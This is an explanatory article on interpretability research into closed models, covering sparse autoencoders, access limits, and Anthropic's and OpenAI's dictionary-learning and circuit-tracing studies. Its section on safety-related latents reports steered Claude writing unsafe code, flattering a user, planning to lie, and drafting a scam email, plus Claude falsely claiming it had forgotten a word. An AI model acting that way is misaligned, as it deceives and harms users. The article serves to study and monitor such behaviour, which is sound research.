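# Interpretability results on closed AI models that outsiders cannot check

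## What can outsiders not see in a closed model?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, contain billions of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights automatically, and nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers who want to know why a model gave a particular answer have to work the rules out from the weights.

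Much of the best-known interpretability work studies models whose developers keep the weights private, so other researchers can read about the analysis but cannot run it. Anthropic has described concepts and intermediate steps of reasoning that its researchers found inside versions of Claude, and OpenAI has published comparable work on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Developers now also cite such findings when they argue that a model is safe, which gives readers some reason to ask how anyone else could tell if a finding were wrong.

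A closed model is one whose weights the developer keeps private, so outsiders see only its outputs. An open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family, has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and inspect. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) examine which kinds of language model research a closed model can support. They conclude that a closed model is enough for a one-off demonstration that some system can do a task, but not for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal states. They know of no closed model whose provider releases those states. Even open weights are only sometimes enough for interpretability, because certain questions also require the training data or the training code.

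### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to thousands, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Claude, GPT and Gemini are all transformers, a type of network whose layers have two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so the state at any position is a running sum, which Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, write out in this way:

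h(l) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(l) + m(l)]

Here h(0) is the token's starting vector, a(k) and m(k) are what the attention part and the MLP of layer k add, and h(l) is the state after layer l. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Activations are all the numbers the model computes while it processes a text, including the residual stream. Unlike the weights, activations change with each text. They exist only on the machine that runs the model.

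A feature is a direction in activation space that researchers interpret as representing a concept. If a model has a direction for "this text is in French", activations should extend much further along it for French text than for English text. Researchers use it as a working assumption that models represent concepts this way. The assumption holds up well for some concepts, but nobody has shown that it holds for everything a model computes.

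A single coordinate of the vector tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space of n dimensions can hold at most n directions at exact right angles to one another, but many more at nearly right angles. As a result, activity along one direction also registers faintly along others. This interference is tolerable as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

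A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to undo superposition. It rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

- encoder: f = ReLU(Ex + b)
- decoder: x̂ = Df + c
- training loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of f)

E and D are matrices, b and c are vectors of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of f is a latent, and the matching column of D is that latent's direction. The squared distance between x and its copy x̂ penalises inaccurate copying. The sum over f penalises activity in the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given text, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Training also has to control the length of D's columns, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty on f without changing x̂, by shrinking f and lengthening the columns to compensate.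 Some SAEs drop the penalty on f and keep only the k largest latents.

As a toy example, suppose the activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced 120 degrees apart. Let the rows of E be the same three directions, the offsets be zero and λ be 0.1. For x = (2, 0), the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, and ReLU leaves f = (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (1, 0), which equals x, so the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If two concepts occur together, so that x is the sum of the first two directions, (0.5, 0.87), the encoder gives about (0.5, 0.5, 0) instead of the correct (1, 1, 0), and the decoder returns only half of x. The squared error is about 0.25 and the loss about 0.35. Three concepts therefore fit into two dimensions, but with errors when they occur together.

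A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a large model can have a dictionary of millions of latents. The training loss doesn't measure meaning, so each latent is at first only a numbered column in that dictionary. A person or another language model then reads the texts on which the latent takes large values and proposes a label. This label is an interpretation, and it can be wrong even when the SAE reconstructs the activations well.

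Researchers can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its activations during a run, or subtracting it, to see how the model's behaviour changes. Or they can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations from labelled examples, such as true and false statements, to find out whether the activations carry that distinction. Like the SAE, both methods need the activations x, which outsiders don't have.

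### What each kind of access allows

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into black-box (send inputs, read outputs), grey-box (some view of the internals, or the ability to fine-tune) and white-box (full activations, gradients and custom training). The paper is for outside evaluators who look for dangerous abilities before a release, but its categories fit interpretability too.

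An outsider who sees only a model's text outputs can vary a prompt, repeat it and compare the answers. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot efficiently cover the space of possible inputs, so failing to find a behaviour is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Michaelov and colleagues add that a commercial product can also contain a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the provider puts ahead of the user's message), filters and web search, and that an outsider cannot reliably separate their effects on the text from the model's.

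Log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, give a narrow but real view of the inside. After the last layer the model rescales the residual stream into a vector z. For each token t in its vocabulary it has a fixed vector u(t), and the dot product z · u(t) is that token's score. Chlenski and colleagues start from the formula

log P(t) = z · u(t) − C

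where C is the same for all tokens and depends on the whole vocabulary, so an outsider who sees only the top few tokens cannot compute it. Subtract one log-probability from another and C drops out, which leaves z · (u(t) − u(s)). If "yes" has probability 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10, and that figure is an exact measurement of z along one direction. An outsider can delete a sentence from the prompt and measure how far the figure moves. All the other directions in z, and every earlier layer, stay out of sight.

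Fine-tuning through an API lets a customer train the model further on their own examples while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Outsiders can then compare the model's behaviour before and after, and can sometimes bring out behaviour that ordinary prompting misses. They cannot directly see which weights changed.

With activations, an outsider can train probes and SAEs and check whether a latent responds as its label predicts. To steer the model, they must also be able to change the activations. With the weights, they can do all of this and more, such as computing gradients, and they have a copy that does not change. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to say whether a number was prime. Accuracy differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions, and neither of those GPT-3.5 versions is still available.

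Companies have reasons to limit outsiders' access. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities alone can reveal details of a model's architecture, and that access to activations and gradients makes it easier to reverse-engineer more of it. They think developers can reduce this risk by letting outsiders run analyses through an interface that keeps the parameters on company machines, or by inviting them on site.

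### What the public gets from Claude, GPT and Gemini

Public access to log-probabilities has shrunk. Google introduced them for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, and Dong (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." About a year later, J_Kvt, a user on Google's developer forum, found in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that the feature still worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but returned nothing on the newer models. A reply in the thread said that this was intended for the 3.X models. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* set October 16, 2026 as the retirement date for the Gemini 2.5 models.

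GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship released in September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor custom settings for how randomly the model picks its words, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting log-probabilities from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, the error is "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models," according to a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. Chlenski and colleagues, who compared open models with closed ones, therefore slightly overstated the restriction when they left out the GPT-5 family on the ground that it exposes no log-probabilities.

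Chlenski and colleagues left out Claude for the same reason. Its API has a layer that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log-probability option as ignored and the corresponding field in the reply as always empty. Anthropic's own interface can return a summary of the model's thinking, the text it produces before its answer, but that summary is also only text. Users also cannot turn down the randomness of the output on Claude 4.7 and later models.

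When a closed model doesn't return log-probabilities, an outsider can estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answer appears. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the answer's probability and n is the number of samples. For an answer with a probability of 1%, it takes ten thousand queries to reach a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, whereas one query used to return the log-probability directly. The method also assumes that the answer is short and that the system doesn't change during sampling.

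Outsiders are also losing access to fine-tuning. OpenAI stopped accepting new organisations on its self-serve fine-tuning platform on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Eight days later, the company will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the two OpenAI models that Chlenski and colleagues had been able to measure, though it says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Most outsiders will then be unable even to send prompts to GPT-4o when they want to check claims about its internals.

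### What it would take to test one claim

In 2024 Anthropic reported that a latent in an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its models at the time, stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. This is about as concrete as claims in the field get. A stranger who wanted to test it would need:

- The weights, or at least a way to run Claude 3 Sonnet on texts of the stranger's choosing and record the activations at the layer where Anthropic attached the SAE.
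- The SAE itself. Training a new one is no substitute, since a second SAE, even on the same activations, need not contain the same latent.
- The data that activated the latent, including the texts on which it was only weakly active. The strongest examples are the ones most likely to fit the label, and a latent for "famous landmarks in San Francisco" could have the same top ten.
- The steering code, with the layer, the strength and the token positions at which Anthropic added the direction, so that the stranger could repeat the intervention and compare it with other directions of the same size.

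An outsider with all four can run the test in an afternoon. They feed in texts about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, along with texts about other bridges, Alcatraz and the colour orange, then count how often the latent is active when it should be and when it should not. Without them, a reader can only judge whether the label suits the examples that Anthropic chose to print. In May 2024 Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a steered version, Golden Gate Claude, but users could see only its behaviour, not the latent.

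### Reproduction, replication and the substitutes

Running that test on Claude 3 Sonnet with Anthropic's own SAE, data and code would be a reproduction, meaning the same analysis on the same model with the same materials. A replication looks for the same finding in a different model or with new materials. A failed reproduction points to an error in the original work or a step the report left out, whereas a failed replication may mean only that the two models differ.

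For a closed model, nobody can attempt a reproduction without the developer's help. Other researchers have four substitutes.

- Replication in an open-weight model can establish that the method works, and that the finding occurs in at least one model that anyone can inspect, but whether the closed model shares it depends on how alike the two are, a quantity that Chlenski and colleagues call surrogate fidelity.
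- Behavioural corroboration, which tests the predictions of an internal claim by looking only at outputs, can refute a claim whose predictions fail, but it cannot establish that the proposed mechanism, and no other, produced the behaviour.
- Tests with known answers, where researchers build or alter a model so that they know beforehand what an analysis ought to find, can establish how often a method is right on such models, but they cannot establish its error rate on a commercial model where nobody knows the answer.
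- Privileged review, in which the developer gives an outsider access or documents that the public does not get, can establish facts about the closed model itself, but everyone else still has to trust the reviewer, and the developer decides what the reviewer may look at.

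## What did dictionary learning find in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4?

Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent comes from a study of whether SAEs, a form of dictionary learning, work on a model of commercial size. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers had used an SAE on a one-layer transformer, but nobody knew whether the method would scale. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., May 2024) reported that it scaled to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in public use. About two weeks later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) reported a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-4.

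### What each team trained

| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the model | Residual stream, halfway through | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through |
| Dictionary size | 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents | 16 million latents in the largest SAE |
| How training enforces sparsity | Penalty on activity | Keep only the k largest latents |
| Active latents per token | Fewer than 300 on average | The same number, k, for every token |
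| Reconstruction | At least 65% of the variance in the activations | Text prediction as good as that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute |
| Dead latents | About 2%, 35% and 65%, from smallest to largest | 7% |

Anthropic's team chose the middle layer because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They chose the residual stream partly because a model can spread one feature over several layers, a problem they call cross-layer superposition. The residual stream is a running sum of the layers' outputs, so an SAE trained on it can capture the parts of a feature added so far but misses whatever later layers add. OpenAI's team chose a layer closer to the output but avoided the last layers, which specialise in predicting the next token.

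A latent counts as dead if it stays at zero over a sample of 10 million tokens. About two-thirds of the latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 12 million live ones. That dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% dead latents when they did nothing to prevent them, and reduced the share to 7% with two changes. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent starts out reading and writing along the same direction, and they added a second training loss that makes dead latents predict whatever the live ones failed to reconstruct.

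The two reconstruction figures in the table measure different things. Templeton and colleagues compared the SAE's copy with the original activations, and as much as 35% of the variance was missing. Gao and colleagues put the copy back into GPT-4 and measured how much worse the model then predicted text. Researchers usually turn this into a score with the formula

score = (L(zero) − L(SAE)) / (L(zero) − L(original))

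where L is the model's prediction loss with the activations set to zero, replaced by the SAE's copy, or left alone. OpenAI's 16-million-latent SAE scores 98.2%, but its makers distrust that number, because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model and makes almost any copy look good. Suppose the loss were 2.0 for the intact model and 12.0 with zeroed activations. An SAE that raised the loss to 2.18 would then score 98.2%, however much that extra 0.18 mattered. So they asked instead how much training compute a model would need to match GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, and arrived at the 10% in the table. Much of what separates GPT-4 from a weaker model is therefore missing from the copy, and outsiders cannot find out which abilities went with it.

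A bigger dictionary helps up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to their GPT-4 SAEs:

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

Here n is the number of latents, and the error is a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. With k = 32, the formula gives about 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million. The second term does not contain n, so an error of about 0.20 would remain however large the dictionary became. The team does not fully understand this remaining error and suspects that part of the activations is unstructured noise. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

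Anthropic's team thinks its dictionaries are probably orders of magnitude too small. It estimates that finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet did.

### How well the labels fit

Templeton and colleagues checked whether labels fit the texts that activate a latent by having Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, score about a thousand activations for each of four latents, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the labels well for all four latents, but weak ones matched less well, and the Golden Gate Bridge latent activated weakly on other San Francisco landmarks.

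The team had picked these four because their labels were simple. For a fairer sample, they drew 100 latents and 100 neurons (single units in the model's MLPs) at random. Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activity on new text. Its predictions were significantly better on average for the latents. The SAE also found more than individual neurons, since for 82% of the latents the team sampled, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

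Measuring whether a latent responds every time its concept appears is harder, and the team says it has no rigorous way to do so at scale. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. The bridge latent was the most active on average in every language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

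Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Concepts got their own latents if they appeared more than about once per N tokens, where N is the number of live latents. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion live latents to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. It may still represent a concept that lacks its own latent by combining others, for example "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

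Larger dictionaries also divide a topic more finely, an effect known as feature splitting. One San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The number of San Francisco latents therefore depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose, and is not a count of the San Francisco concepts in Claude.

The GPT-4 labels rest on less evidence. Gao and colleagues report latents that respond to one concept in several languages, or to technical ideas such as algebraic rings. They also tested whether single latents could separate the classes in 61 classification tasks, such as sentiment or language identification, and the scores improved as training went on. But they say a large share of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, don't fit one clear concept. OpenAI's own summary, *Extracting concepts from GPT-4*, says the company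 has no good way to check whether an interpretation is valid. Willison (2024), in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, a post on his software blog, described a latent he found in OpenAI's browser that seemed to respond to three unrelated things: divine approval, patients telling their doctors what medicines they take, and reports sent to the Admiralty.

Automatic scoring can miss this kind of mess. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scores high on one common test, because the test rewards an explanation for covering cases where the latent is active and barely penalizes it for covering cases where the latent is inactive. Anthropic's comparison with neurons used a related method, so overly broad explanations could have inflated its scores too, though they would probably have raised the scores of neurons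 as well as latents.

### What happened when the researchers changed the latents

A label can fit every text that activates a latent even if the model never uses the latent for anything. Anthropic's team therefore tested latents by fixing them at chosen values while the model ran. Their best worked example is a latent for errors in code. It responded to the misspelt variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, to division by zero and to invalid function inputs, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When they set it to three times its highest observed value, Claude produced an error message for correct code. When they set it to minus five times that maximum, Claude gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

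"Scaling Monosemanticity" also traced one small inference, in which Claude 3 Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much Claude's preference for Sacramento over Albany fell. The five latents with the largest effect stood for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt instead asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect, as one would hope.

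The Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the original prompt, so anyone looking only at strong activations would have missed it. The team calls the example somewhat cherry-picked and says that on some other prompts the method found mostly latents for the input or the output, with no interesting steps in between.

There is little causal evidence for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues ran their main causal measurement on GPT-2 small, an open OpenAI model from 2019. Zeroing one latent in that model affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the possible next tokens, while zeroing one raw coordinate of the residual stream affected about 60%. The narrower effect is what one would expect if each latent stood for something specific.

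### Safety-related latents

Templeton and colleagues went looking for latents connected to harm, and found many. Some of them changed Claude's behaviour dramatically:

- **Unsafe code.** With this latent at five times its maximum, Claude wrote a C program with a buffer overflow (it reserved one byte too few for a string) and never freed the memory. Ordinary Claude did neither.
- **Sycophantic praise.** A user claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". Ordinary Claude said that the idiom was old, and steered Claude called the user an unmatched genius.
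- **Secrecy.** At five times its maximum, this latent led Claude to plan, in a scratchpad for its reasoning, to lie to the user.
- **Scam emails.** Claude normally refused to write an email asking for money. At ten times the maximum it wrote one asking for a million dollars.

The team also found latents for biological weapons, for treacherous turns (betraying someone after gaining the upper hand), and for biding one's time and hiding one's strength. In one experiment, the team asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had. This was false, because a transformer can't delete part of its input. A latent for internal conflict was active just before that answer. When the team raised its activation to twice its maximum, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not forget it. Raising a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

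"Scaling Monosemanticity", Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, distinguishes between knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying, and cautions that finding latents for concepts like deception shouldn't change anyone's view of how dangerous a model is. Training text is full of betrayals, flatterers and killer robots, so it would be surprising if a model lacked these concepts. When the researchers asked Claude about itself, latents for ghosts, entrapment and AI that threatens humanity became active, but the paper warns that this does not imply malicious goals. A model might use the concept of harmful AI to explain that it was trained to be harmless. The paper also says that the work doesn't show any of the latents to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be.

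The steering strengths are another reason for caution, because holding a latent at five or ten times its highest observed value puts the model in a state that ordinary text may never produce. The experiments show that the direction can cause the behaviour, but not whether Claude uses that direction when it flatters someone unprompted.

OpenAI's safety examples come from GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues found latents for profanity and for child sexual content, and pushing the profanity latent below zero made the model swear much less.

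### What the companies released

Anthropic published a browser for looking up latents and the texts that activate them, but it did not release the SAEs. It also left out Claude 3 Sonnet's size, removed the units from some plots and used a simplified tokenizer for display, citing safety and competition.

OpenAI gave outsiders more to work with, releasing its training code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a browser covering both GPT-2 small and the largest GPT-4 SAE. According to a notice in the browser, quoted by Willison, only 65,536 (about 0.4%) of the GPT-4 SAE's 16 million latents are available, and the example texts come from The Pile, a public dataset, instead of OpenAI's internal training data. Visitors can read these examples but can't feed in new text. Gao and colleagues published the work at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025, so it has passed peer review,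 but reviewers don't normally rerun the experiments.

### The same phenomena in open models

Anyone can check the scaling result on GPT-2 small with OpenAI's code. The part of the error that a larger dictionary can remove falls roughly as n^−0.26, where n is the dictionary size, or about 45% for each tenfold increase. On random noise with the same number of dimensions, it falls only about 9% (n^−0.04), so the SAE is using real structure in the activations. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found a similar pattern in vectors that summarise whole scientific abstracts. For astronomy abstracts, with 16 active latents, the error fell as n^−0.12, or 24% per tenfold increase.

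Larger open models now have public dictionaries too. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, with SAEs for every layer of its 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Llama Scope, from a group led by researchers at Fudan University, has 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each, and its makers also observed feature splitting. Anthropic's largest dictionary has about 256 times as many latents as the bigger of these, so a rare concept found in Claude's dictionary but not in Llama's may be missing only because Llama's dictionary is too small.

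*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2024 by the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a closer comparison on steering. Goodfire followed much of Anthropic's recipe to train an SAE on the residual stream at layer 19 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and put it behind a public chat interface. Steering also worked in this model, even though Goodfire never set a latent above its highest observed value, so the effect doesn't depend on Anthropic's extreme settings. Goodfire also found harmful latents and filtered out a large share of them before the release.

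Goodfire also had difficulties that are relevant to Claude. Some latents reliably steered the model it studied, while others that looked almost identical had little or no effect. Its researchers suspect cross-layer superposition, because later layers may rebuild the part of a feature that the SAE did not capture.

They also found "echo" latents, near-duplicates that respond to similar texts. The sparsity penalty allows these because two latents at strength ½ incur the same penalty as one at strength 1. Turning up one echo was usually enough to produce a behaviour, but preventing a behaviour often meant turning down several. Most of Anthropic's demonstrations involve turning a latent up, but making a model safer by suppressing a latent for unsafe code would be the harder operation.

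The choice of training text also mattered. Goodfire's Llama dictionaries trained on general web text transferred poorly to chat, and the company suspects that many latents that control behaviour respond to the special tokens that mark up a conversation. Anthropic trained its SAEs on text similar to Claude's pre-training data, with no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers, which Templeton and colleagues list as a limitation. Given Goodfire's result, Anthropic's dictionaries may have missed latents that are important to how Claude behaves as an assistant.

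Goodfire shut down its demo and API in February 2026. The Llama weights remain public, so another group can still train a new SAE on the same model.

### Doubts about SAEs in general

An SAE may find patterns in the text that have little to do with what the model has learned. Thomas Heap and his co-authors reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights got automated interpretability scores close to those of SAEs trained on transformers with learned weights. Even a random network carries information about each input word into its residual stream, so a latent can respond to a specific word or phrase even though the network has learned nothing.

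For Claude, this weakens the comparison between random latents and neurons, because sensible labels alone don't show that the SAE has found anything Claude learned. It weakens the Kobe Bryant and code-error experiments much less, because they changed the answers of a model that could already do the task.

A more practical complaint is that simpler tools often work better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025 the DeepMind interpretability team behind Gemma Scope said it would give SAEs lower priority. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, ordinary probes on the raw activations beat probes built from a limited number of SAE latents, most clearly on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data.

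Defenders of dictionary learning reply that a probe only finds what somebody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues had already made this argument in 2024 using their forgetting experiment. They would not have guessed that a latent for internal conflict mattered there. They also compared some of their latents with directions computed from the same few example prompts by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones. They could not interpret any of these directions, and most failed to steer Claude as intended.

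These results are compatible because Anthropic's simple directions came from a handful of examples, while DeepMind's probes had a proper training set. An SAE looks most useful when nobody knows yet what to search for, and a probe is the better choice once the concept is known and there is enough labelled data. Monitoring a model for a known danger such as deception is closer to the second case.

Researchers also can't discover a concept that is missing from the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues cite a test on a model trained to play the board game Othello, where researchers knew which facts about the board to expect, and the SAE found only 9 of 180. If Anthropic or OpenAI showed that a deception latent was active during a test, an outsider would have some reason to look more closely at that test. The outsider would learn much less from a report that no such latent was active, because the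 SAE could have failed to reconstruct the relevant part of the activations, the concept could be too rare to have its own latent, or the computation could happen in a later layer.

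## What did circuit tracing find in Claude 3.5 Haiku?

In the Kobe Bryant experiment, single latents in Claude 3 Sonnet affected an answer. But an SAE describes the residual stream at only one layer, so it can't show how one latent leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on tracing those links. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) sets out the method and tests much of it on a small 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lightweight commercial model Anthropic had released in October 2024.

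The main tool in circuit tracing is the attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Building one takes several steps, most of which leave something out.

### How the researchers build a graph

They begin by training a transcoder, a network like an SAE that imitates what a layer computes instead of copying its activations. It reads what goes into an MLP and predicts what comes out, using a few active features from a large dictionary. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

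- features at layer l: a(l) = JumpReLU(E(l) x(l))
- imitated MLP output: ŷ(l) = D(1→l) a(1) + … + D(l→l) a(l)
- training loss: sum over layers of ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ · sum over features of tanh(c · ‖D(i)‖ · a(i))

Here x(l) is the residual stream that layer l reads, y(l) is the MLP's true output, and E and D are learned matrices. D(i) is everything feature i writes, a(i) is its activation, and c is a constant the researchers choose. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. The factor ‖D(i)‖ controls the length of what a feature writes, which SAE training also has to control.

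Cross-layer transcoders let a feature write to many layers to address cross-layer superposition. For one prompt about capital cities, a separate transcoder at each layer of the research model produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced this chain with features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warn that its causal structure differs from the model's. The longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, which the shorter graph leaves out.

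The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features across all layers. The team trained it on about 16 billion tokens, including fine-tuning data, which was missing from the training data for the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs. On average, about 235 features are active per token, and the normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%. The research model's largest transcoder has 10 million features and an error of about 11.5%.

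Next, the researchers replace every MLP's output with the transcoder's and leave attention unchanged. They call the result the replacement model. This is a harsh test because errors in one layer feed into the next. For the research model, the replacement had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test left out easy tokens by using only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The 50% figure doesn't carry over to Haiku, whose transcoder has nearly twice the error.

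Because the copy is only half right, it is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt, called the local replacement model. At every layer and token position, they add back an error term, the difference between the true MLP output and the copy's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the normalization scaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected version matches the original's output exactly, but this is no evidence for the method, because the same correction would make an untrained transcoder match too. The method's value depends on how much of the computation the features account for and how much is left to the error terms, which nobody can interpret.

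With attention frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold, and the influence of one feature on another becomes a simple product:

influence of s on t = a(s) × w(s→t)

The influence of feature s on feature t is a(s) × w(s→t), where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is the total weight of all paths from s's output to t's input through the residual stream and the frozen attention. The input to a feature is the sum of these influences. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a Dallas feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 towards a Texas feature, so it contributes 2. If a "state" feature contributes 1 and an error term contributes −0.5, the Texas feature receives 2 + 1 − 0.5 = 2.5, and it is active if its threshold is below 2.5.

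A short prompt can produce millions of these connections, so the team prunes the graph. For each node, they turn the sizes of the incoming influences into shares that add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's importance is the sum over all paths to the output. If A is the matrix of shares, the sum is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If Dallas features supplied half the input to Texas features, and Texas features supplied 40% of the input to "Austin", the path would count for 0.2. The team keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and connections by a factor of about 500, but the pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes.

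Researchers then read the example texts for each remaining feature, label the feature, and group features that seem to play the same role. They group them by hand because none of the automatic methods that Ameisen and colleagues tried was good enough. The simple diagrams in the two papers show these groups.

The earlier steps describe the replacement model, so the last step returns to the original. The researchers multiply the activation of a group of features by a factor, often negative, and change the MLP outputs over a range of layers to match. If suppressing a group weakens later groups in the graph and changes the answer as expected, they count that as support for the graph.

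Some of the agreement between the graph and the tests is automatic. Within the chosen range of layers, the direct effects on other features have to match the graph, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's answer. They also usually try several ranges and use the one with the largest effect, and they normally keep attention frozen during the test. However, they chose their labels and groups before measuring any effects.

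Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more broadly and found that one feature's influence on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of actually removing the first feature. When they disturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the results were fairly similar one layer later but grew less similar over further layers. Short links in a graph are therefore more trustworthy than long chains.

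### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin" with 98% probability. It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin. The answer alone doesn't show which it did.

In the graph, features for Dallas and, to a lesser extent, "state" activate a group of Texas features. In parallel, features for the word "capital" activate a group that pushes the model to name a capital. Together, these two groups raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through a group that the team labels "say Austin". The Dallas features also activate the "say Austin" group directly, but more weakly.

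Labelling the features involves judgement. One feature in the "say Austin" group responds to landmarks in central Texas, and the team put it there because "Austin" is the word it promotes most. One of the Texas features responds to texts about law and government in the state, a subject that has little to do with the question.

When the researchers set the Dallas group to minus two times its normal activation, the model's leading answers became Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%), which are capitals of the wrong states. When they suppressed the name-a-capital group instead, the model stopped answering with capitals.

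They then ran a sharper test. They collected the features that stood for California in a matching prompt about Oakland, suppressed the Texas group in the Dallas prompt, and switched on the California group in its place. They did the same with other places:

| Group that replaced Texas | Strength | Most likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
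| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

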